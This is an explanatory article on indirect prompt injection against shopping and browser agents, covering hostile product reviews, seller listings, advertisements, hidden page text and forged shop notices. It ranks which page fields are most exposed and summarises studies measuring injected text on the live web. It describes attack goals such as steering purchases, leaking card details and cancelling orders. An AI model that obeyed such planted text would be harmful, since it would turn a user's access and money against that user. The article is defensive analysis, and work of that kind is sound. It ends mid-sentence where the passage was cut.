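# Prompt injection through product reviews and other third-party web content

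## How a product review reaches an agent as an instruction

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model. The attacker places instructions in text that the model will process, and the model follows them instead of, or as well as, those of the person it works for. On a shopping site, that text can be a product review. A shopper asks an AI system for a recommendation, and the system reads the reviews, one of which contains an instruction addressed to AI systems. The attacker only needs permission to post a review.

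### Agents that shop and agents that read

An agent is a language model that works in steps. At each step, it reads the result of its last action, chooses the next one, and acts through tools such as a search engine or a browser. A shopping agent finds, compares or buys products for a user. A research agent reads many web pages and writes an answer or a report. A browser agent operates a web browser directly, often in a session where the user has already logged in. One product can fit all three descriptions.

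OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a fairly typical case. The user states a need, and the system asks a few clarifying questions, searches the web for prices, availability, reviews, specifications and images, and returns a buyer's guide after some minutes. If the user has memory on, the system also draws on past conversations, so it may be handling private details alongside text it has just read on a retailer's page. At launch, the user still had to click through to the retailer to pay. Under a later scheme, described in OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), merchants also send product feeds and promotions directly to ChatGPT, so their text can reach the agent without it opening a page.

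Other agents operate the browser themselves. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two of them, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, in a working mock-up of an online shop that supports everything from search to checkout. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, also count tools that only extract product data from listings or watch a page for changes. These tools cannot buy anything, but they still pass text from strangers to a model.

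### One request, followed through

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to find a kettle under $40 with good reviews. The table shows what the agent does in one shop. Its third column lists what enters the context, which is all the text and images the model receives when it produces its next output.

| Step | What the agent does | What enters the context | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Receives the task | Standing instructions on how to behave; the request | The agent's developer; the user |
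| 1 | Looks at the shop's front page | Menus, banners, promotions | The shop; advertisers |
| 2 | Searches for kettles | Product titles, prices, star averages, sponsored entries | Sellers; advertisers; the shop, which computes the averages from customers' ratings |
| 3 | Opens the page of one kettle | Description, specifications, photographs, delivery terms | Mostly the seller |
| 4 | Opens the reviews | Review titles and text, star ratings, reviewers' names | Anyone whom the shop allows to post |

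Then the agent chooses. It either writes a recommendation or puts a kettle in the basket.

A real run would repeat steps 3 and 4 for several kettles. When the agent chooses one, the user has still written only eight words of the context, and sellers and strangers have written a good part of the rest. Security engineers call such material third-party content because neither the user nor the agent's developer wrote it. The shop serves all of it from the same web address, so a rule such as "trust this shop" admits the reviews along with the delivery terms. For that reason, Khodayari and colleagues, who searched the public web for injected text, recorded who had put each passage there: the site's operator, a contributor with a listing or job advertisement, or a user who had left a comment.

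The developer cannot simply keep reviews out of the agent's input, because the user asked for a kettle with good reviews. To complete the task, the agent has to read strangers' opinions and let them influence its choice.

After a few plausible remarks about boiling times, a review might ask any AI agent to choose a particular kettle at $39. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* gives the public a similar example, in which an assistant doing holiday research finds instructions in a review or a comment on a listing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats every webpage an agent visits as a possible route for such an attack. The attacker in the kettle example has little power. Wang and colleagues limit their attacker to product reviews, the ratings attached to them and the details that sellers supply, with no ability to alter the shop's software, the agent's standing instructions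 or the state of the browser. The hostile text reaches the model by the same path as honest text.

### The loop, and the boundary it lacks

The same paper gives the process a compact notation. Call the user's task x. At each step t the agent makes an observation oₜ, which may be the page's code or a screenshot, and then takes an action aₜ. The model bases that action on the whole history so far:

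hₜ = {x, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ}

aₜ = A(hₜ)

Here A stands for the whole agent, including the developer's standing instructions. In the kettle example, o₁ is the front page, a₁ is the search, o₂ is the list of results, a₂ is the click on a kettle, o₃ is its product page, a₃ is the click on the reviews, and o₄ is the reviews. The agent computes its choice, a₄, from {x, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, o₃, a₃, o₄}. The user's request, x, and the reviews containing the injected text, o₄, are both entries in this history, and nothing in the formula gives x a different status from the rest.

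The history also accumulates, so o₄ is still part of h₅ and h₆ when the agent goes on to the checkout, unless the developer has built the agent to trim or summarise what it has read. An instruction in a review can therefore take effect several steps later, on a page that contains nothing hostile, and someone who inspects only that page will not find the cause.

The loop has no enforced boundary between instruction and data. Developers can and do mark the boundary by labeling web content as untrusted and training models to give priority to the user's words. But the labels are more text in the same context, and the training only makes a model more likely to follow the user. The model may well ignore the planted order, but no component of the agent guarantees that it will. With models from 2025, the attacks by Wang and colleagues succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the agent and the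 model behind it.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older problem that programmers have largely solved. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. A careless program pastes whatever a customer types into a search box straight into an SQL command, so a customer who types a fragment of SQL can make the database carry out a command the programmer never wrote. In both kinds of injection, text supplied as data is treated as an instruction.

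Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program gives the database a command with an empty slot for the customer's text, and supplies the text separately. Because SQL has a formal grammar, the database's parser can work out which words are commands without reading the contents of the slot, so the database treats anything the customer typed as a value to look up.

A language model has no separate slot for data like the one in a parameterised database query. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a database engine distinguishes between performing an operation and storing a value. A language model receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Developers can mark the data or train the model to prefer real instructions, but these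 measures add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. The post concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one parameterised queries provide for SQL injection. This is an expert's judgement about what is likely for current language models, and it has not been proven.

The difficulty is worse because an instruction and an opinion can have the same wording. "Get the steel one, not the glass one" is an instruction when the user types it and an opinion when a reviewer does, so grammar cannot distinguish them. A developer also cannot have the agent ignore everything a page tells visitors to do. Shops ask visitors to pick a colour before adding an item to the basket, or to enter a postcode to see delivery dates, and an agent that ignored such text could not finish many purchases.

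David C recommends instead comparing the agent to a "confused deputy", a security term for a component that has privileges and is tricked into using them by someone who doesn't. The kettle agent may hold the user's login, address and saved card. The reviewer has none of these, but gains some use of them if the agent obeys the review. On this view, developers should assume that the agent will sometimes be fooled and ask what it could do when that happens.

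### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the hostile text enters through the user's input x, changing it to x′. In the familiar case, a user attacks the developer by typing instructions meant to override the developer's, for example to make a chatbot reveal its hidden configuration.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves the user's prompt unchanged and alters the environment, where the agent encounters the change while carrying out an honest request. A hostile review is one example. If the agent reads the reviews on the user's behalf, the user may never see the passage that redirected it. Wang and colleagues use direct injection only as a reference condition, because it gives the attacker access to the prompt, which no reviewer has. Test results for the two forms are therefore not interchangeable, and the indirect figures are the relevant ones for assessing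 the risk from reviews.

Some cases fall in between. When a shopper pastes a review into a chat window and asks for an opinion on it, a stranger's text arrives through the direct channel. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes this route, in which a user unknowingly pastes hostile text from an attacker's site. Knowing who typed or pasted the text therefore doesn't reliably show who wrote it.

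Greshake and colleagues also named the indirect form in that paper. The term prompt injection dates from 2022, and until early 2023 people mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that a model that retrieves documents also takes in whatever their writers have put in them. They tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page a user had open in the Edge browser, and found that instructions on the page could steer it even when they were hidden from the user. Their evidence is a set of demonstrations on Bing Chat and on test applications built around GPT-4, without success rates. They also foresaw abuses close to the kettle review, such as assistants that conceal certain sources or insert undisclosed advertisements.

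Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. The comparison conveys how much an attacker might gain, but it is less helpful for planning a defence, because code runs or fails by fixed rules, while a model may follow an instruction in the text on one run and ignore it on the next.

Shopping through AI services has grown quickly since then, though a person still usually makes the purchase. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits from AI services to US retail sites rose 91% from the year before. That figure counts clicks on links, and Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) notes that Adobe's release does not give the share of all visits that came from AI services. *KI-Shopping* (2026), from the German trade publication etailment, reports that Shopify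 counted 6.6 times as many orders through AI channels over the Black Friday weekend as in 2025, and that automated agents still placed far fewer orders than people did.

### What a hostile review can contain

A command to the agent is the plainest case, and the one that the word "injection" fits best. It may ask for a purchase, as in the kettle example, or for something unrelated to the user's request. Wang and colleagues tested objectives that include disclosing the user's personal or payment details, tampering with an order, cancelling a rival seller's order and sending the agent into a loop. A passage's function determines whether it is a command. To separate real injections from tutorials and news articles about them, Khodayari and colleagues asked whether the text worked as an instruction to an automated system or merely quoted and explained one. By this test, a customer's complaint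 that other reviews contain hidden commands is not an injection.

A false claim in a product review can mislead an agent without containing any instruction. A reviewer might falsely write that a rival kettle leaked within a week, or that this one switches itself off when empty. The agent can correctly treat every word as data and still recommend the wrong kettle. Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not help, because the user wanted the agent to weigh such claims. Fake reviews are far older than agents, but a shopper using an agent may now see only a confident summary, without the odd phrasing or suspicious run of five-star ratings that might have revealed the fraud.

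The third kind of text imitates part of the page. A reviewer writes a few lines that look like a notice from the shop, such as a recall or a condition of sale, and the agent treats them as the shop's own words. Wang and colleagues include spoofed platform notices among their attacks. The layout gives human visitors some protection, because the notice appears in a review box under a reviewer's name. How much of that layout reaches the model depends on the page format, and converting the page to plain text can remove most of it. A forged notice may contain an instruction or only a false statement, so this kind overlaps with the other two. Because the forgery misrepresents who wrote the text, a developer can check for it only by keeping a separate record of which field each passage came from and who could write there.

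## Finding which pages and fields outsiders can write to

A record of who can write to each field starts with a list of every place along the agent's route where third-party content can enter. To build this list, the developer runs a few typical tasks, saves exactly what the model received at each step, and works out who could have written each passage. Viewing the page in a browser is less reliable because the page often differs from the saved context. In a test shop, the developer can also type a different harmless marker word into each field, then search the saved context for those words to see which fields reach the model.

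### Strangers' text on a reputable site

Websites had a version of this problem long before agents existed. In cross-site scripting, an attacker posts code where a site expects ordinary text, such as in a comment box. If the site carelessly copies the code into its pages, every later visitor's browser runs it as the site's own, with that visitor's login. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan et al., 2026) calls the agent version cross-site prompting, which it defines as an indirect prompt injection, placed on a benign site, that manipulates a visitor's agent. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to order the best-reviewed bow from a shop, and a planted review tells the agent to reply with the user's card details.

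Both attacks use the site's own features. The agent posts the card number publicly through the reply box under the review and never leaves the shop's site, so a rule against visiting unknown sites would not prevent the theft.

However, the defences against cross-site scripting don't work against prompt injection. Sites clean what users submit so that browsers display code as text, and they put advertisements in isolated frames with limited permissions. Cleaning, like the defence against SQL injection, relies on the recognisable form of code, which a hostile review lacks. The browser keeps the frames separate from the page, but that separation is lost once the agent's software copies the advertisement and the page into one context. Villa and colleagues argue that no filter could give a provable guarantee without censoring everything users write. The shop may also have no bug to fix, since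 it is displaying the review as intended. Much of the work therefore falls to the agent's developer.

An inventory should cover more than cross-site prompting. Villa and colleagues leave out fake reviews that only make the agent prefer a product, and treat them as a matter for the platform's moderators. A developer who cares about bad recommendations also has to list the fields that carry false claims, though these are mostly the same fields.

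Villa and colleagues also sort page content by origin into four categories that can serve as labels in an inventory: the site's own content, users' content such as reviews, content from hosted parties such as marketplace sellers, and external content such as advertisements. The right label is often clear from the page's code, which is made of nested elements. A review usually sits inside an element whose heading or internal name contains a word like "reviews".

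To test how reliable this structure is, Villa and colleagues examined 5,664 pages, half from heavily visited sites and half from recorded browsing tasks. Language models marked 90,408 places where outsiders' content appeared. Only 1,086 of them (1.2%) had anything beneath them in the page's tree that an agent could click or fill in, so outsiders' content and the site's buttons are usually in separate branches. In 992 of those 1,086 cases, a structural sign such as a heading came before the clickable element. The researchers checked pages by hand while refining the models' instructions, but the models produced the final labels, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. Software could still probably draft much of an inventory from a page's code for a person to correct.

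### What outsiders can write, field by field

**Reviews and star ratings.** An attacker can post a review on a rival's product as easily as on their own. The reviewer also sets the star rating, so the rating isn't an independent check on the text. Wang and colleagues tested whether agents compare the two, using a planted review that pushed the agent to cancel an item. When the rating contradicted the review, the attack's success rate fell from 55.56% to 19.44% with GPT-5 but stayed at 86.11% with Gemini-2.5-Flash. Even where the comparison helps, it offers little lasting protection, because the attacker can choose a rating that matches the review.

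Customers and sellers write **questions and answers** on the product page. An answer may have more influence than a review because it looks like help.

**Seller titles and descriptions.** A seller writes only about their own products, but each product's title appears in the search results, on the product page, in the basket and usually in the order confirmation. The agent may therefore read it again at each step up to payment.

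**Product images.** Sellers supply most of the pictures, and some shops let reviewers add their own. Wang and colleagues ran a small study in which BrowserUse with GPT-5 had to pick the best of three packs of Diet Pepsi. With the original pictures and no ratings shown, it chose the 12-pack in 70% of runs, the 8-pack in 20% and the 15-pack in 10%. When the researchers added false bestseller badges and similar cues to the picture of the 15-pack and changed nothing else, it chose that pack in 76.67% of runs. When the page also showed a low rating for the 15-pack, the figure was 23.33%.

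Each condition had 30 runs, so the three figures for the 15-pack represent 3, 23 and 7 choices. The jump from 3 to 23 is too large to put down to luck. Wang and colleagues read the 7 as a weaker effect that the low rating failed to remove, but they report no runs that combined the low rating with the original picture, and a difference between 3 and 7 out of 30 could easily be chance. The badges also contained false claims, not instructions, so it is unclear how often the agent would obey an instruction printed in a picture.

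**Advertisements and embeds.** Outside companies place advertisements in the shop's advertising space, and embeds display posts from services such as social media. They give an attacker some options that a reviewer lacks, such as pop-ups. Villa and colleagues built their attack tests around pop-ups like those that advertising networks deliver, whereas Wang and colleagues excluded pop-ups because reviewers and sellers can't create them.

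**Search snippets, comparison blogs and forum threads.** A snippet is the line or two that a search engine shows for each result. It often comes from the page itself, so the page's author can put text in front of the agent before it opens the page. A comparison blog's owner controls the whole site and may earn commission on the products it recommends. Any forum member can post, and a post can contain text that other members never see. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) reports hidden text in 3.4% of 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub, where programmers discuss code. Hidden text can be harmless, so this figure measures the opportunity for attacks, not their number.

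**Parts that no shopper sees.** A server sends HTTP headers, which are lines of technical information, before the page. The page's code can contain programmers' comments, metadata for link previews, structured data that describes the product to search engines, and alternative text that describes images to blind visitors. About 70% of the injected passages that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were in places that browsers never display.

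On a shop's site, only the operator can normally write headers and code comments. Shop software often fills structured data and alternative text by copying the seller's title and description, and sometimes customers' reviews, so outsiders' text can reach these fields too. The inventory should list each copy separately, since an agent that never opens the reviews may still receive a review through the structured data.

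### Ranking the exposure

The table ranks these fields for a browser agent that can buy from a marketplace. Villa and colleagues identify reviews, seller listings and advertisements as places where outsiders can write. The columns marked "est." contain estimates based on how such sites commonly work, not on measurements. A developer should replace them with facts about the sites the agent visits.

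| Rank | Field | Who can write there | Cost to the writer (est.) | Moderation (est.) | Would a shopper notice? (est.) | Does the agent read it? (est.) | Distance from purchase (est.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviews and star ratings | Customers, or anyone with an account | Low; sometimes the price of the product | Filters, then complaints | Only in the reviews they open | Usually, if quality matters to the task | A few clicks |
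| 2 | Seller titles and descriptions | The product's seller | A seller account, which the shop can close | Automated listing checks | The title, yes; a long description, often not | Almost always | Same page, and again in the basket |
| 3 | Product images | The seller; sometimes reviewers | As for listings or reviews | Some checks | Large print, yes | Only if it receives images | Same page |
| 4 | Questions and answers | Customers and sellers | Low | Often lighter than for reviews | Only if they scroll down | Sometimes | Same page |
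| 5 | Advertisements and embeds | Advertisers and outside services | The price of a campaign; little for a social post | The advertising network or outside service | Often ignored | Often, unless blocked | Any page |
| 6 | Search snippets | The author of the page behind the result | A page that ranks well | Search engine's spam filters | Yes, if they see the results | Almost always in a web search | Several steps |
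| 7 | Comparison blogs | The owner, contributors and commenters | Low for a new site, high for a trusted one | The owner alone | Yes, if they visit | Often, for research | Several steps |
| 8 | Forum threads | Members | Low | Volunteers, after posting | Yes; other members may object | Often, for research | Several steps |
| 9 | Metadata, structured data, alternative text | The operator; sellers and reviewers through copying | Nothing beyond the original post | Same as the original text | No | Depends on page format | Same page |
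| 10 | Code comments and HTTP headers | The site's operator | Nothing on one's own site | None | No | Rarely | Any page |

The ranking gives most weight to whether the agent reads the field, because text that never enters the context can't affect the agent. An experiment by Wang and colleagues gives this some support. They started BrowserUse at different points on the way to a planted review. The attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs that began at the shop's front page and 97.2% of runs that began at the injected text. Based on the runs they inspected, they attribute the gap to agents that failed before reaching the review. A more capable agent would reach the review more often, so it might be more exposed.

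The second factor is how close the text is to the purchase. Text on the product page can influence the agent while it is choosing what to buy, whereas advice on a blog must still influence the agent after several more steps and whatever it reads in between. The third is the cost to the writer. Moderation and the chance that a shopper would notice the text matter least, since moderation varies so much between sites and a user who has delegated the shopping may never see the page.

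Reviews rank just ahead of seller text because a stranger can easily attack any product and has little to lose, whereas the shop can identify a seller and close the account. In a shop that accepts reviews only from confirmed buyers and lets anyone open a store, seller text should probably come first. Images rank near the bottom for an agent that receives only text.

The order is quite different for a research agent. Snippets, comparison blogs and forum threads come first because they make up most of what it reads, and it may never visit a product page. Comments and headers also matter more, because the operator of an unfamiliar site is as much a stranger as any reviewer.

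### What each page format lets through

The "depends on page format" entry in the table can move a field a long way up or down. The agent's software converts the page into a form the model can process, and each form keeps different parts of the page. One such form, the accessibility tree, is the outline that a browser builds for screen readers. The table gives typical behaviour, though conversion tools differ.

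| Page format | Text hidden from shoppers | Signs of who wrote a passage | Words inside pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full server response | Kept, with headers and code comments | Kept | Lost |
| HTML | Kept, without headers | Kept | Lost |
| Markdown made from the page | Depends on the converter | Headings and links kept; internal names lost | Lost |
| Plain text stripped from the HTML | Text hidden by styling kept; comments usually lost | Mostly lost | Lost |
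| Accessibility tree | Alternative text kept; some text hidden by styling kept | Headings and roles kept | Lost |
| Screenshot | Mostly lost | Visual layout kept | Kept |

*PhantomLint* (2025) lists several ways of hiding text from readers, such as white letters on a white background, and notes that the text remains when someone exports the document. Converting a page to plain text can therefore give a model these words without the styling that would have shown they were hidden. It also removes the boxes that separate visible reviews from the rest of the page, so a forged recall notice in a review may look like an ordinary line between the specifications and the delivery terms.

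Developers convert pages mainly because HTML is long and expensive for a model to read. *MemoPhishAgent* (2026), which describes an agent that looks for fraudulent websites, compares HTML with Markdown and plain text. Both Markdown and plain text needed fewer tokens than HTML. Markdown performed about as well as HTML, while plain text lowered accuracy by a few points, probably because it discarded headings and links. Headings and links also help to separate a review from the rest of the page.

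Khodayari and colleagues tested how a page's format affects how often models follow injected text. They took 100 different injected passages from the live web, gave each page to 13 models in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models followed the injected text in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with HTML, 1.1% with a structured snapshot of the rendered page, and 0.2% with the full server response. The rate was highest for small models given plain text, at 8%.

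The rates for HTML and full responses are low partly because many of those pages were too long for the models, which produced no usable answer in 20.3% of runs with HTML and 25.8% with full responses, against 0.7% with plain text. Without the failed runs, the rates are about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for full responses, so most of the gap remains, unless the pages that failed were also the most dangerous ones. The plain-text rate may also be too low, because text extracted from a page doesn't include its headers, so any passages in the sample that came from headers couldn't have worked in that format. The test involved summaries, and its rates don't apply to an agent that shops.

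"Plain text" is also ambiguous. In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025), the researchers saved both the full HTML and the text that a browser displays. Text taken from the rendered page leaves out elements that the styling turns off, while a simple tag-stripper keeps them. White-on-white words may remain in both. Markdown is ambiguous too. An agent that fetches a GitHub comment in its original Markdown receives notes that the website never shows, but Markdown made from the displayed page may omit them.

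Screenshots exclude most hidden text because they show only what the browser has drawn. But they include the words and badges in product pictures, which an agent reading HTML would miss unless the alternative text repeated them. An agent that receives both a screenshot and the page's HTML is exposed to the content of both.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, warn that converting a page to another format may remove or alter an injection. Their collection of attacked pages can't be used to measure how often this happens, because they kept only pages where the injected text appeared in all four of their formats. Detectors' accuracy also varies by format, so a developer needs to build the inventory from the format the agent uses and recheck it when that format changes.

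Rich formats preserve signs of authorship, but a stranger can forge them. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks in which outsiders' text imitates information the agent trusts, such as a passage's source label or a button's identifier. The researchers found weaknesses of this kind in three web agents, including Claude in Chrome and NanoBrowser, that let an attacker choose what the agent clicked. A label inside the text is therefore only a hint, and the developer has to keep the separate record of origins where nothing written on the page can change it.

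### When the agent reads only some of the reviews

A popular kettle may have hundreds of reviews, and an agent rarely reads them all. Suppose there are N reviews, m of them hostile, and the agent reads k chosen at random. The chance that it meets at least one hostile review is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k reviews from N. With 200 reviews, one of them hostile, an agent that reads ten has a 5% chance of meeting it. If five are hostile, the chance rises to about 23%.

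But agents seldom choose at random. Many read whatever the shop shows first, which may be the newest reviews or those with the most "helpful" votes. Strangers cast those votes too, so the votes belong in the inventory. Other agents search the reviews for passages that match the user's question. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) tests attacks through social media and similar pages with this kind of search. Software cuts each page into passages of fixed length, ranks them by shared words or similarity of meaning, and gives the model the top three, five or ten. A hostile review that discusses what the user asked about then has far more than a 5% chance of reaching the model, while one about something else may never reach it.

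A hostile review also makes up a larger share of a short selection. It might be one of ten reviews rather than one of 200, with fewer honest customers to contradict it. Cutting pages into passages can also separate a review from the heading that identified it as a review. If the software labels each passage with its origin before cutting, the label stays with the text.

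## Estimating how often injected text appears on the live web

The chance that an agent encounters a hostile review depends on how many hostile reviews there are, a number the calculation above assumed. Two large studies of live pages come closest to measuring it. Khodayari and colleagues searched an archive of the public web, while Chen and colleagues collected pages that a working browser agent had opened. Both teams counted pages rather than reviews, and their results differ largely because they used different sources and different criteria for what to keep.

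### Searching an archive of the public web

Khodayari and colleagues used Common Crawl, an archive of pages copied by an automated crawler. They processed about half of the October 2025 edition, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Running a detection model on so many pages would have cost too much, so they searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. To build the list, they took examples from research papers and industry reports, then swapped in other verbs and nouns to catch variants.

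The phrases matched 27,860 passages, including harmless ones in tutorials and news articles. Software grouped matches that had the same wording and position, and two reviewers judged the groups, checking individual passages when they were still unsure. They accepted matches in HTTP headers without inspection because such phrases have no ordinary use there. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts. That is about one page in 124,000.

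The table shows who put the text there. The last column divides the page counts by 1.2 billion.

| Who placed the text | Injections | Share | Pages | Hosts | Pages per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 80.6% | 7,491 | 179 | 6.2 |
| Contributors of job postings, listings and similar content | 2,124 | 17.6% | 2,058 | 25 | 1.7 |
| Users, in comments | 220 | 1.8% | 127 | 81 | 0.1 |

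For a shopping agent, the second and third rows matter most, since one covers sellers' listings and the other would cover reviews. The first row is less relevant than its size suggests because more than half of the operators' injections (5,408) were in HTTP headers, which few agents read.

The average also doesn't show how unevenly the text is spread. An operator can add a header to thousands of pages with one setting, whereas 2,000 injected listings on one marketplace may come from 2,000 different people. Khodayari and colleagues therefore treat the number of hosts as the better measure for operators' text and the number of pages as a useful addition for contributed text.

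They call their result a lower bound, and it probably undercounts injections in reviews more than those in text written by site operators. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawlers, and most of what it stores is static. If a shop loads its reviews by script after the page opens, the archive may not contain them.

Moderation adds another bias, because a single snapshot is far more likely to catch a passage that stays up for a year than one that a moderator deletes after two days. Of the injected pages that also had an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then, but because of this bias, the figure is weak evidence that injections usually last a long time. When the researchers reopened pages in January 2026, they could no longer find 1,583 of the 4,608 passages that had been in ordinary page elements, in some cases because a listing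 had closed.

The phrase list misses subtle wording, disguised text, most languages other than English, and words inside images. Chen and colleagues' collection gives some idea of the size of this gap. About 11% of its injections contain no English. Another 11% are labeled mainly as instructions to ignore earlier instructions, whereas all ten of the most widespread templates that Khodayari and colleagues found use that device. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues' collection gives each page only one such label and a passage may combine several devices. Still, a search based on well-known phrases will mostly find injections that use them. The same caution applies to Khodayari and colleagues' finding that 99% of the injections openly try to replace the model's task, since the list was largely designed to find such text.

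### What the planted text asks for

To study the purposes of injected text, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387. This larger set can be used to compare the injections' purposes but not to estimate how often injections appear on the web, because the researchers searched Censys and Shodan by phrase and had no total number of pages to divide by.

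More than half of the passages in the set (8,469) are instructions to produce corrupted output, such as strings of random numbers. Many others are defensive. Site owners use 4,093 to forbid the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 to expose bots, usually by asking any AI system to include a telltale phrase in its reply. Only 13 are attempts to extract secrets or hidden instructions.

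Commercial manipulation is a smaller category. The researchers counted 1,040 injections, on 1,006 pages and 35 hosts, that promote a product or other content. They also counted 502, on 431 pages and 85 hosts, that tell the model to write a positive review of a business or a piece of work. These 502 were not necessarily found in customer reviews. The two counts may overlap because a passage can have more than one label.

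The 10,000 most popular domains generally had lower injection rates than the rest. However, shopping sites, job boards, web hosts and phone companies had elevated rates even among some of the more popular domains.

Some individual pages are closer to the kettle example. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) describes injections on live sites. It comes from Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products that filter web traffic. One page contained hidden off-screen instructions for an agent to buy running shoes. Others contained instructions for an agent to subscribe to a paid plan, donate, or send $5,000 to an account the attacker controlled. A spa's website included instructions for AI systems to write only praise and to claim that the spa was better than its competitors. A fraudulent advertisement for "military glasses" contained 24 injection attempts aimed at AI systems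 that check advertisements before approving them, along with fake customer comments for human readers.

The people who ran or built these pages appear to have written the passages themselves. The passages are good evidence that people want to steer agents' purchases, but they don't establish that anyone is using reviews on someone else's shop to do it.

Unit 42 also reports that 28.6% of the injections it detected were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data, and 9.5% to get approval from an automated moderator. The text was in plain view in 37.8% of cases, whereas Khodayari and colleagues found that 87% of theirs were invisible to a human visitor. Much of that difference may be due to HTTP headers, which make up about half of Khodayari and colleagues' enlarged set. Unit 42's figures are shares of its own detections, so they can't be used to estimate how common injected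 text is on the web as a whole.

Google scanned and compared several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each containing two to three billion pages. Software searched for known phrases, Google's Gemini model classified the intent of each match, and people reviewed the results. The scan found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to deter crawlers, and attempts by businesses to promote themselves over rivals. One promotional passage was so elaborate that Google thought an automated marketing tool had written it. Most injections looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and few used methods from recent research.

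Google also reports that detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but without the underlying counts a reader can't tell whether this represents dozens of pages or thousands. Google's headings label only data theft and destructive commands as malicious, so the rise probably doesn't include product promotion, which Google put under search engine optimisation. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that researchers at the security company Forcepoint also published evidence from live sites in the same week.

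None of these sources reports a shopper who lost money because an agent obeyed planted text. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed success even for the advertisement-checking attack. This is only weak evidence that no losses have occurred, because scans of web pages don't capture purchases made in users' sessions, and a user who receives a slightly worse product may never suspect the reviews.

Khodayari and colleagues' summary trials, described earlier, partly show how often such text works once a model reads it. The models obeyed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%) and pointed it out in 838. In six runs, a model recognised the injection but still followed it. Small models given plain text had the highest rate of obeying, at 8%.

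These rates are far below the 42% to 69% that Wang and colleagues recorded with attacks written for shopping agents. The gap is probably due partly to better-written attacks and partly to the difference in tasks. Advice to choose a certain kettle fits into a shopping task more easily than a request for random numbers fits into a summarization task. Multiplying 8 pages per million by 1.6% therefore wouldn't give the risk to a shopper.

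### Pages that a working agent had opened

BrowseSafe++, the collection that Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, is built from pages that a deployed agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. Perplexity, which sells a browser agent, led the work with researchers from Purdue University.

The agent already had a classifier model to detect prompt injection, as well as 25 text patterns that serve as cues. The researchers took all of the roughly 603,000 pages that the classifier flagged, plus up to 3,000 pages a day that matched a cue. They then reduced this pool in several stages.

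| Stage | Pages left |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier or matched by a cue | 1,152,315 |
| Duplicates removed | 1,092,957 |
| Judged by three models to contain an injection | 58,036 |
| Rewritten to remove private details | 48,092 |
| Rendered in four formats and checked | 33,561 |
| Final review | 32,187 |

In the third stage, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each judged every page twice, and a page was kept if at least four of the six votes were positive. Another model then replaced names, brands and other identifying details with fictional ones but left the injected text unchanged. People inspected about 10% of the rewritten pages.

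The finished collection has 38,675 attacked pages, including 6,488 that the researchers added from BrowseSafe, an older collection of synthetic attacks. The two sources have quite different mixes of sites, as the table shows for the types most relevant to shopping and research agents.

| Type of site | Production pages | Older synthetic attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and blogs | 11,713 | 312 | 12,025 |
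| Forums | 4,925 | 401 | 5,326 |
| Marketplaces | 1,082 | 279 | 1,361 |
| Search results | 554 | 144 | 698 |
| Checkout pages | 69 | 114 | 183 |
| All types, including those not listed | 32,187 | 6,488 | 38,675 |

Most of the attacked checkout pages are therefore synthetic. The production set includes only 69, collected over more than a year. Marketplaces and checkout pages together make up 3.6% of the production set. Users may have sent the agent to blogs far more often than to shops, so that small share doesn't mean that shops are safer. Comparing the two would require knowing how many pages of each type the agent opened.

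In 9,960 of the 38,675 pages, or about 26%, the injected text is in a user-generated block. This category is the most likely to include product reviews, though it can also include forum posts and comments. At least 3,472 of the 9,960 pages come from production, because the older set has only 6,488 pages.

Only 65 pages have the label "ranking/review poisoning", but this is not a count of hostile reviews. Each page has exactly one label for attack type, which describes how the text tries to persuade the agent. A review that promoted a kettle by giving the agent a new role could therefore be among the 9,672 cases of role manipulation instead. The figure does suggest that text openly aimed at rankings or reviews is a minor part of what the classifier and the cues detected.

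The goals also differ from those in the Common Crawl study. Unauthorised action is the largest category in BrowseSafe++, with 16,707 pages, at least 10,219 of them from production. One likely reason is that browser agents also visit shared documents, email and web apps, where attackers have more to gain. Another is that models assigned the labels in one study and people in the other.

Several steps in the construction make the collection a poor guide to frequency, although it remains useful for training and testing detectors:

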